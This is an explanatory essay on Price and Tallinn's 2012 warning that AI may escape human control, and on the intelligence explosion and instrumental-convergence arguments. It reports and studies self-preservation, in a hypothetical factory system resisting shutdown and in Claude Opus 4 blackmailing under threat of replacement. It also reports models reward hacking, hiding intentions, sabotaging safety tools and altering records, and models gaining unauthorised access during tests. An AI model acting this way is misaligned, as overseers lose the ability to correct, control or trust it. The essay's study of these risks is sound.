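# Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn's 2012 warning that AI may escape human control

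## What Price and Tallinn said in 2012

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn warned that people might one day lose control of artificial intelligence (AI), and asked researchers to start working on the problem early. In August they published *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. In November the University of Cambridge publicised a research centre that the two men were planning with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, and Price told the press that intelligence would probably escape the constraints of biology in this century or the next.

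I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, had raised the worry in 1965. He argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. All AI in 2012 was narrow AI, which handles particular tasks such as chess or speech recognition. Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Good had in mind machines well beyond that level. Price and Tallinn added little to his argument, but they wanted universities to treat it as a serious subject.

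### A taxi in Copenhagen

Price came to AI from the philosophy of time. He directed the Centre for Time at the University of Sydney before moving to Cambridge, where he became Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy in October 2011, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Huw Price*. CSER's *Jaan Tallinn* describes Tallinn as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. He was also once an investor in the AI company DeepMind and one of its directors, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

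Price and Tallinn met by chance in the summer of 2011, when they shared a taxi in Copenhagen. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an article for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalled Tallinn saying that he spent much of his time trying to improve humanity's odds against AI, which he thought as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price already knew the idea, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone from the software business. On 30 August 2011, Tallinn told a physics conference in the city that machines superior to people might wipe out humanity, and that he had no doubt someone would build such machines soon. The physics blogger who reported the talk, in Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), admitted having nothing intelligent to tell him.

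Price already knew Rees, then Master of Trinity College, who had been warning for years about human-made catastrophes, especially from biotechnology. Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles, and he took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity. This led to the plan for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Price used the term only for such risks from human technology, excluding asteroids and volcanoes, which he thought were better studied and arguably smaller risks.

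The 2012 warnings came from three founders who had a plan for a centre but no research programme yet. Cambridge first announced the centre in April 2012, according to a post on the forum Less Wrong, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). In the discussion under that post, a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute said that CSER had founders but no employees and was still looking for seed money. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, written for a national research assessment, dates the founding to November 2012. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

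### The August essay

Price and Tallinn begin with bomb disposal. People handle a suspicious package as carefully as they can, and these days they send a robot to look at it. But what if, Price and Tallinn ask, the robot is the danger? "Some commentators", they write, think AI deserves the same wariness. They then cite the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. When asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, Vinge replied, "Yes, but only briefly". He meant that once computers matched people, nothing would stop them from quickly going much further. Vinge called this the technological singularity and doubted that it would be good news for humans.

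Price and Tallinn then address AI's poor record. The field had been through several "AI winters", when funding dried up because researchers had promised too much, and some people took this as evidence that machines would never reach the human level. Price and Tallinn answer that doubters once said the same about heavier-than-air flight, even though birds showed it was possible. Brains likewise show that intelligence is possible, so a sceptic needs some reason why technology can never do what nature did. Machines were also improving. Moore's law, the observation that the computing power of a chip doubles about every two years, still held, and narrow AI was taking over one domain after another. In their view, human ability stays level while machine ability climbs, and the two lines "seem destined to intersect".

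Computers' successes so far had hurt some grandmasters' pride and caused a few glitches in the financial markets, and Price and Tallinn admit that none of this looks like a catastrophe. They attribute most of the argument from here on to people they call "the pessimists", who reply that some domains matter far more than others, and that the most worrying are those that control the speed and direction of technological progress itself. Programming is the obvious candidate. If computers became better programmers than people, they could write their own successors, and progress would run at the speed of silicon instead of the speed of human thought and communication. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and beyond it the future would become radically unpredictable.

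The pessimists see no reason to count on a machine much cleverer than people caring about what people care about, though it could. Humans value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history that computer programs do not share. Hostility has the same animal origin, so there is no particular reason to expect that either. The pessimists fear an indifferent machine, one that neither likes nor dislikes people and gives their interests no weight. By building such machines, people would risk giving up control of the planet, and their position relative to the machines would then be roughly that of gorillas relative to people today.

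Price and Tallinn commit to very little about timing. Nobody knew exactly what separated human thought from the learning algorithms of the day, so nobody could say how wide the gap was. They mention a study by the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who thought that scanning and emulating a human brain might become good enough around the middle of the century to reproduce human performance on a computer.

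The essay ends by returning to its comparison between AI and a suspicious package. Police send in a robot even though hardly any suspicious packages turn out to be bombs. Price and Tallinn argue that suspicion of AI would likewise make sense even if there were good reason to think the risks very small, and they add that nobody knew enough to say even that. They ask readers to stop treating intelligent machines as "the stuff of science fiction" so that serious research can begin on how to hand intellectual work to machines safely. They see some cause for optimism because developers were still building AI, but only if somebody investigates the risks.

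### How much of the argument is their own

In the August essay, Price and Tallinn make only a few claims of their own, and none is a prediction of disaster. They think it is hard to maintain that machines will never reach the human level, they think caution is reasonable when so much is at stake, and they want research. They mostly attribute the warnings about indifferent machines and the loss of the planet to the pessimists, whom they do not identify as a group. They give no probability for any of these outcomes. Years later, Price told the journalist Richard Sergay, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, that his rough guess at the existential risk from AI over the century was between zero and 10 percent, and added that he was no expert.

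Tallinn was sometimes a pessimist himself, and Price was less pessimistic. On 1 February 2012 Tallinn gave a public lecture in Cambridge, which Loveless (2012) summarised in *The Intelligence Stairway* for the university's Centre for Science and Policy. In that summary Tallinn puts the case much more firmly than he and Price did six months later. He foresees AGI, then an intelligence explosion, then the loss of human control over the Earth's future, with ecological catastrophe "almost inevitable" once a machine can take charge of its own destiny. He thought AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in a program, and he wanted policy to guard against this. He gave no figure for the probability of AGI beyond saying that it was above zero. In January 2013 Price wrote that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi, though he added that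 Tallinn was not always that gloomy either. They may have chosen to describe what "the pessimists" think because both could put their names to such an account while disagreeing about the odds.

### The box in the title

"Can we keep it in the box?" sounds like a question about confinement, such as whether people could lock a clever machine away from the internet. Researchers were debating that question at the time. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined methods of controlling an "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach raised considerable difficulties.

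Price and Tallinn discuss none of this, although they cite other work by two of the three. The only boxes in their text are the suspicious package in the first sentence and the "skull-sized" ones in which nature put human intelligence. They also don't consider an off switch, which Price told Sergay years later would not be enough. They propose finding out what is in the package, and influencing how people put it together, while there is still time.

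### The November remark

Cambridge publicised the centre on Sunday 25 November 2012, and the Associated Press (AP) reported on it the same day. In the AP report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), Price called it "a reasonable prediction" that at some point in this century or the next "intelligence will escape from the constraints of biology". When that happens, he said, "we're no longer the smartest things around", and people may be powerless before "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

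It is slightly unclear which news agency first obtained this quotation. According to the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, Price said it to the French agency AFP, and the technology site SiliconANGLE repeated that credit on 27 November in *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat*. But the same words appear in Hui's report, which a Canadian news site ran with an explicit AP credit as *Cambridge University to open centre studying the risks of technology to humans*. The website io9 also credited AP at the time, in *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*. No AFP dispatch with the quotation has come to light. Price may have spoken to both agencies, or the BBC may have confused them. The Philippine Inquirer and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn both printed the AP text under an AFP photograph, which could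 lead to such a mistake, though there is no evidence that it did. Anyone quoting the remark can safely credit AP and note that the BBC named AFP.

Price was more guarded in the university's own press release, University of Cambridge (2012), *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*. He said that "we may well be facing one of the major shifts in human history" in this century or the next, when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology. Hui's report gives the same period, which runs to the end of the 2100s, but there Price called it a "reasonable prediction" that this "will" happen. In the release he also said that nobody could predict this with certainty, and gave that as the reason for studying it. The difference deserves little weight, because Price's confidence also varied within a single piece in January 2013. He wrote of "strong reasons" to think the moment was near,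 and a few paragraphs later said only that he saw no good reason to believe it would never come.

Some four or five years after the remark, by Price's reckoning, Sergay asked him what he had meant by escape. Price answered that people would share the planet with a lot of non-biological "stuff" that was, in many respects, as smart as they were. It need not be AGI. Many specialist machines, each good at one part of what people do, would also count. He expected much of this to be useful, but cautioned about giving powerful machines the wrong goals. So escape from biology, in his sense, is the point at which machines do what human intelligence does, as well or better, which does not by itself mean that anyone has lost control.

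### Three separate claims

The 2012 warnings contain at least three separate predictions: that intelligence will escape biology, that it will then grow explosively, and that people will lose control, meaning they will no longer be able to direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their world. The texts differ in which of these predictions they include and in how firmly the speakers commit to them.

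| Text | Escape from biology | Intelligence explosion | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's lecture, February 2012, in Loveless | Foreseen, with a probability "above zero" | Foreseen | Foreseen, but perhaps avoidable "if we're smart" |
| Price and Tallinn in The Conversation, August 2012 | In their own voice: hard to rule out, and the lines "seem destined" to cross | Good's and Vinge's idea, if computers become better programmers than people | A risk, according to the pessimists |
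| Press release, University of Cambridge, November 2012 | "May well" come this century or next | Possible, if computers learn to program as well as people | Possible: the explosion "might be the point we are left behind" |
| Price in Hui, November 2012 | A "reasonable prediction" for this century or the next | Absent | A risk once machines are smarter |
| Price in the New York Times, January 2013 (Price) | "Strong reasons" to think it is near | Good's idea, which Price's own argument does not need | No forecast, but no compelling grounds for confidence that people will come through well |

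None of these claims follows from the one before it. Machines could equal people at most intellectual work and then improve slowly. They could improve very fast and still do what people ask. People could also hand over control gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

The August argument relied heavily on the intelligence explosion. The pessimists feared that machines would take over programming, that progress would then speed up beyond anything people could follow, and that control would pass to whatever was driving it. Hui's report doesn't include this step. In it, Price goes straight from machines that are smarter than people to people at their mercy, and a reader may fairly ask why a smarter machine would not simply remain useful. His answer is that the machines would be ones "whose interests don't include us", so the argument in the version most people read depends almost entirely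 on whether that is true.

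## The forecast that machines will surpass human intelligence

Price and Tallinn's concern about whether smarter machines would care about people depends on the forecast that such machines will exist. They argue for this forecast in a few paragraphs of the August essay and recommend an article by the Australian philosopher David Chalmers for a fuller treatment. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, breaks the forecast into steps. People will build machines at least as intelligent as an average human, then machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow, and then superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, and he sets aside obstacles such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Someone can accept one step and reject the next,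 and the evidence for each is quite different.

### Brains, birds and aircraft

The case for human-level AI begins with the August essay's argument that brains prove intelligence is possible, as birds prove flight is. Chalmers gives two versions. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does, and that the simulation would be human-level AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

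The physicist Roger Penrose resisted this by arguing that no ordinary computer can do what human thought does. Chalmers replies that Penrose still treats the brain as a physical mechanism that uses unusual quantum processes, and engineers could in principle use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objected that a perfect simulation of a brain might have no mind. Even if he is right, a machine without a mind could still write programs, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument. Others think a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways no machine could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as closed.

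In January 2013 Price answered such objections more bluntly, saying, "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." In his view, intelligence lets people control their environment far better than any other species can, so the question is whether machines might control it better still. If they could, it would be little comfort that they couldn't write philosophy or appreciate the sublime.

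Price had two more arguments against the view that machines must stop short of human intelligence. The first, an existence proof he called the "blow to the head", was that human success comes mostly from "the glop inside our skulls", and whoever understands the glop knows in principle how to do the same thing artificially. In the second, the "blow from below", he challenged doubters to say how far AI could get, perhaps to the level of a fish or an early mammal, and what biology does beyond that point that no machine could possibly do. Price had no idea what the answer might be.

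This argument is awkward for doubters, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since an obstacle can exist before anybody has identified it. It also doesn't show when such machines will arrive. People had watched birds fly for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Price conceded that working out how biology produced intelligence might be beyond people for the foreseeable future, and asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on that. His question is a reason for caution, but it gives no reason to expect the machines soon.

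No existing brain shows that something cleverer than a human can exist, but Price pointed to the constraints under which brains evolved as a reason to think it can. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, and Price (2016) added in *We need the best of human intelligence* that it runs on about as much power as a 20-watt light bulb. Engineers don't have to work within either limit. Price allowed that biology might still have reached a maximum level of intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach one recently.

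### The rising curve

Price and Tallinn argued that machines were likely to surpass human intelligence, not just that it was possible, by comparing a rising curve of machine ability with a level line of human ability. But their curve combines two quantities. Moore's law concerns how much computing power fits on a chip, while the advance of narrow AI concerns which tasks machines can do. Doubling the power of a chip does not double the ability of the program running on it. Machine ability could also keep rising, but more and more slowly, and never reach the human level.

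Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on hardware more openly and based his dates largely on its steady improvement. If he was wrong, he wrote, people would see hardware curves begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving some very powerful computers on which nothing ever "woke up". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, accused Chalmers of extrapolating from computing power in the same way, and of reading too much science fiction. The complaint about extrapolation is fair against Vinge's dates and the curve in the August essay, but not against Chalmers's article, which treats software as the main bottleneck and hardware trends as a poor guide. In 2010 Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

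Human ability may also rise. Vinge noted that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so machines working alone would have to overtake people who improve along with their tools. This is consistent with Price's argument, because he counted technology that alters human minds as another way around the limits of biology.

Machines have become more capable since 2012, much as Price and Tallinn expected, but denser chips are only part of the reason. They wrote in The Conversation that Moore's law "shows little sign of slowing down". Chipmakers have since disagreed about whether it still holds, and AI companies can buy more chips without waiting for denser ones. In April 2026 Tallinn told Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu, that the world was spending roughly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, including energy.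 According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests their designers expected to stay hard for years.

Price and Tallinn listed driving among the skills at which machines had already "trumped" people, a claim that was premature in 2012 and is arguable now. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). That same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Price and Tallinn also suggested that robot drivers might completely rewire economies "in the next decade or so". By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides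 a week, but its business, though large, had not rewired an economy.

The mid-century date they cited was for brain emulation, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Progress came instead from machine learning, in which developers set up a learning algorithm and the system acquires its abilities in training. Tallinn says of current AI that "it's not built, it's being grown". Chalmers had included machine learning among the possible routes, and he calls a learning system extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Improving a brain emulation, by contrast, only makes it a more faithful copy, no cleverer than the original. There is therefore less reason to expect machine learning to stop at the human level if it gets there.

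### Progress at the speed of silicon

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines than people could. Good concluded that such a machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Price and Tallinn quote his phrase about the last invention but omit the condition.

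Price and Tallinn's own version replaces machine design with programming. They treat two processes as one, while Chalmers separates them because either could happen without the other.

One is a speed explosion. If computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers says physics rules out infinitely many doublings, though human brains are probably so far from the physical limits that the process could still go a long way. But a faster program isn't necessarily cleverer. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever have a human insight.

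The other process is the intelligence explosion, in which the programs do get cleverer. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation builds a successor 10 percent more capable than itself, the forty-ninth generation is more than 100 times as capable as the people who started the process. Chalmers also considers gains that halve with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, in which case capability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Machines improve machines in both cases, and Good's argument does not show which to expect.

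Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would set in so early. He argues that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing important. This single example is weak evidence for a general law about machines. His better reply is that even a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

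He also shows that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and the ones people care about. The connection must be established separately, because programs could become superb at writing programs and remain mediocre at medicine or diplomacy.

A shortage of resources could also limit self-improvement. Most feedback loops in nature stop because they run short of something, such as energy. A program that thought of a hundred improvements in an hour would still need chips, electricity and time to train new models and find out which improvements worked. Chalmers expected energy to last for many generations of machines, and expected the machines to find more. Tallinn adds that AI now helps to design chips, so better AI can ease part of the bottleneck. He suggests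 imagining an AI company that replaces its staff one by one, including the chief executive, and carries on developing AI, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that somebody, human or machine, would not want one.

### How much of the work AI now does

Programming, Price and Tallinn's own example, has the most striking figures. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed papers for a stock-market listing in October 2026. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) and TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) both reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. In February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single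 digits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 groups at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration with AI,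 and none of it was fully autonomous.

Neither figure amounts to an explosion. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic reported smaller gains on more direct measures. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were contributing eight times as much code as in 2024, but the median answer in a company poll of 130 research staff was that they got about four times as much done. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

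Arithmetic explains much of the gap. If writing code took half of a researcher's week and now takes no time, the researcher gets through only twice as much work, because the other half takes as long as before. If a quarter of all the work took no time, the whole would go about a third faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had already become a bottleneck. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a summary of an essay the company published in June, adds that AI still has most trouble with research taste, which means judging which questions are worth pursuing, and with alignment, which means giving AI the goals its developers intend.

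An explosion would require each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next by at least as much as the previous generation did. Neither the share of code nor the share of research measures that. Both have risen very fast, which would happen early in an explosion but also during ordinary automation that later slows down. Anthropic plans to publish its research measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), which should help to distinguish between these possibilities. Outside scrutiny has not yet settled the matter. The evaluation group METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the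 evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers.

Anthropic is trying to bring the process about. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI develop its own successors. He also notes Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

### Whether intelligence has escaped

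Price gave more than one test for his November remark. The looser one, from his later interview with Sergay, requires only that there be many specialist machines that are in many respects as smart as people. Machines now pass that test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Anyone who had held that great mathematics separates humans from machines would have had to draw the line elsewhere.

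Machines do not yet meet the harder test in Price's 2013 article, which is to control the environment better than people do. Tallinn said in April that people can still pull the plug, because AI cannot develop and maintain its own infrastructure. Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way, and in Anthropic's survey of its own research, a person was still involved in every kind of task. So intelligence has escaped biology in a growing number of fields, but it still depends on people to keep the machines running.

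The forecast required little foresight about timing, because it covered the period up to about 2200 and would have been equally right if nothing had happened before 2190. Other people predicted more specific dates, though not all for the same event.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Good in 1965, in Vinge | A machine far beyond any human, more probably than not before 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, with surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 |
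| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI, with surprise if it came within three decades, but a better than even chance before 2100 |
| Tallinn in April 2026, in Manifold | "Probably years, not decades" |

Good's forecast was wrong, and the period Vinge predicted ends in four years. Expert opinion in the years after the warning was closer to Chalmers's view. In 2016 Price wrote that most AI specialists thought human-level machines more likely than not within the century. Tallinn estimates a much earlier date, but he calls his estimate highly uncertain and says he mostly defers to people who study the question, in particular to a forecast called AI 2027.

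## The claim that smarter machines would be indifferent to people

Machines could control the world better than people do and still leave people no worse off. The pessimists in The Conversation doubt that this would happen by itself. Their argument has five steps:

1. People value what they do, even survival, because of their evolutionary history.
2. Computer programs do not share that history.
3. So by default machines need not share human values, though they need not be hostile either.
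4. A more capable power that controls the environment of others, and gives their interests no weight, can destroy them as a side effect.
5. So people who build such machines risk handing the planet to something indifferent to them, and to life and a sustainable environment.

Having no reason to expect machines to share human values is different from having a reason to expect alien ones, so in the third step Price and Tallinn write only that machines "might" care about people as much as people care about bugs on a windscreen.

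Gorillas illustrate the fourth step. People are driving them towards extinction, mostly without hating them, by controlling the environment in ways that make it hard for gorillas to survive. Price made the same comparison in November, in Hui's report, where he worries that computers will direct resources towards their own goals at the expense of human concerns, much as people have spread across the planet and used up what other animals depend on. In this sense, the machines' "interests don't include us". Yet many people are fond of gorillas and pay to protect them, which suggests that even machines that cared a little about people could do the same damage if they kept putting other interests first.

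Price and Tallinn also mention corporations, which people sometimes call psychopaths when nobody restrains them. The pessimists fear that AI would be similar, only much cleverer and faster. In one respect, corporations are a better comparison than gorillas, because people design them. Everyone at a firm may love their children and dislike pollution, and the firm may still poison a river if that is profitable. But a corporation needs staff and customers, who can leave, and courts can fine it or break it up.

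### Why a machine would compete with people

This argument has a gap. If people care about survival only because they evolved, then a machine that did not evolve should not mind when someone switches it off. It also does not eat or need somewhere to live, and Price and Tallinn do not explain why it would compete with people for anything.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If it picked whatever actions best served that goal, it would try to stay switched on, because it couldn't play chess while off. Nobody would have to program it to value its own existence.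 It would also gather matter and energy so that it could play more chess, and protect its goal from anyone who might change it. Omohundro thought it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

Three months before the August essay, Bostrom (2012) put the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only final goal might be to calculate the decimals of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals, including survival and resources, help with almost any final goal, so many kinds of agent are likely to pursue them. He dislikes calling these goals "drives" because the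 word suggests an urge, whereas an agent can pursue them the way people file tax returns, to avoid the trouble that not filing would cause.

This fills the gap. Evolution made people value survival for its own sake, while a machine could pursue it as people file tax returns.

Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and act on it. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being, a machine could have that skill and be unable to grasp them. This reply shows that intelligent machines could be indifferent, but not that they are likely to be. For that, Bostrom also needs his claim that a machine with one simple goal is probably easier to build than one with human values, and he gives little support for it.

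Bostrom also limits the instrumental argument in ways that popular versions leave out. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives. For an agent that has no easy way of gathering resources, or has equally powerful rivals, gathering more may not be worth the effort. His most worrying point is that a machine calculating pi might cooperate with people only until cooperation stopped producing more decimals, then turn against them. A machine's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it became powerful.

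### The furniture factory

In January 2013 Price gave an example of how this could happen by accident. He had heard people who worried about AI say that the main threat may come from "dumb optimizers", machines with simple goals, such as producing IKEA furniture, that discover they can produce vastly more by taking control of resources people need to survive. Price wrote that nobody expects such a factory to do philosophy, and asked whether that made it less dangerous.

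Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a furniture factory and scores it on output. The system first rearranges the machinery, which everyone welcomes. Once that yields no further gains, it needs more wood, electricity and land to raise output. Other people need these things too, but their needs don't count towards its score. If the managers try to shut the system down, they become an obstacle to making more furniture.

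Whether the system has a reason to resist depends on how long the closure lasts, how much it raises later output, and how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 chairs a day. Closing it for 30 days of repairs loses 30,000 chairs, but if the repairs raise output by a tenth, the factory makes up the loss in 300 days. A system that plans several years ahead would favor that closure but would have a strong reason to prevent a permanent one. If it planned only until the evening, it would have no reason to resist anything done to it overnight.

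So the disaster requires a system that plans far ahead, has an open-ended goal, and has the ability and access to get what it needs. An obvious precaution is to replace the open-ended goal with a quota. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make 32 paperclips, and argues that it might still gather resources without end to keep checking that it had made 32. But this happens only if the extra checking uses up nothing the machine values and the machine has nothing better to do, so a designer could prevent it by penalizing the use of resources.

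A system able to outwit the managers would presumably also understand that they never wanted this. That may not help, because a system can know what people want without acting on it, just as a confidence trickster can understand what his victims want and still cheat them.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a more technical criticism by the philosopher Gallow, who asked what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found some bias towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but none towards survival, to which he would give no better than even odds. This weakens the claim that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on. It is less reassuring about real systems, because developers do not pick goals at random. They want AI that can finish long tasks, which it cannot do if someone switches it off.

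### Machines that learned from human writing

The second step of the pessimists' argument, that programs have no share in human history, is less convincing now. Developers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and then train them further to behave well rather than leaving their values to default. Bostrom had allowed that a machine made by copying a human brain might inherit human motives, but he warned that the copying could corrupt them.

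But training may not produce the values that developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot, not to collect the coin, and nobody could have told the difference while the coin stayed there. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing those people that the systems' answers were correct, but did not improve the answers.

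IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a more disturbing case, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers trained an experimental model in real coding environments that the company had used to develop Claude. The model learned "reward hacking", or finding shortcuts that score well without doing the task. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. According to the newspaper's headline, it hid its intentions 70 percent of the time. The study shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not that it usually does.

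Models can also learn bad behavior from human writing. In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, The Jerusalem Post reported. In one run the model read emails suggesting that someone would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The rate of blackmail and other insider misconduct reached 96 percent in some tests. Such misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

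This looks just like what Omohundro predicted, but Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the model picked up the idea from stories people had written about machines, rather than working out that survival would serve its goals. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, which supports the view that developers can correct bad values once they find them, though they may not find them all. In later case studies, Anthropic described models that acted against a user's instructions in less obvious ways, for instance by altering records or steering a human coworker.

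A related objection is that gorillas did not design humans, had no say in what humans would value, and cannot pass laws about humans. Price and Tallinn were hopeful for much the same reason. This difference helps people only as far as designers can tell which values they have put into a machine, and the coin experiment shows how a designer can be wrong about that without noticing.

### What the scenarios leave out

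Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, criticise this whole way of arguing. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, institutional and economic conditions that out-of-control AI would need. Most papers treated AI as an isolated agent whose abilities simply grow. The furniture factory example has the same fault, because it doesn't explain why people would go on selling the factory wood and keeping it connected to the grid.

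Bareis and colleagues also complain that many papers tie the danger to machine consciousness without showing that machines can be conscious. This complaint doesn't apply to Price, who cares only about what machines can do. They single out a paper by Leggett, who reverses the comparison with corporations. He thinks people have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could, and that its growth is the thing to worry about.

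An incomplete scenario can still come true, and filling in the missing conditions may make it more or less likely. According to the International AI Safety Report, loss of control would require that AI systems can undermine human control, that they tend to use that capability, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity. The August essay deals with capability and values but has almost nothing on deployment. Competition may also push companies to spend less on safeguards, according to the report, so the economic conditions that Bareis and colleagues find missing from the essay could be part of the danger.

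### Unintended actions in 2026

Several incidents have shown how AI models treat bystanders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four, all during security tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

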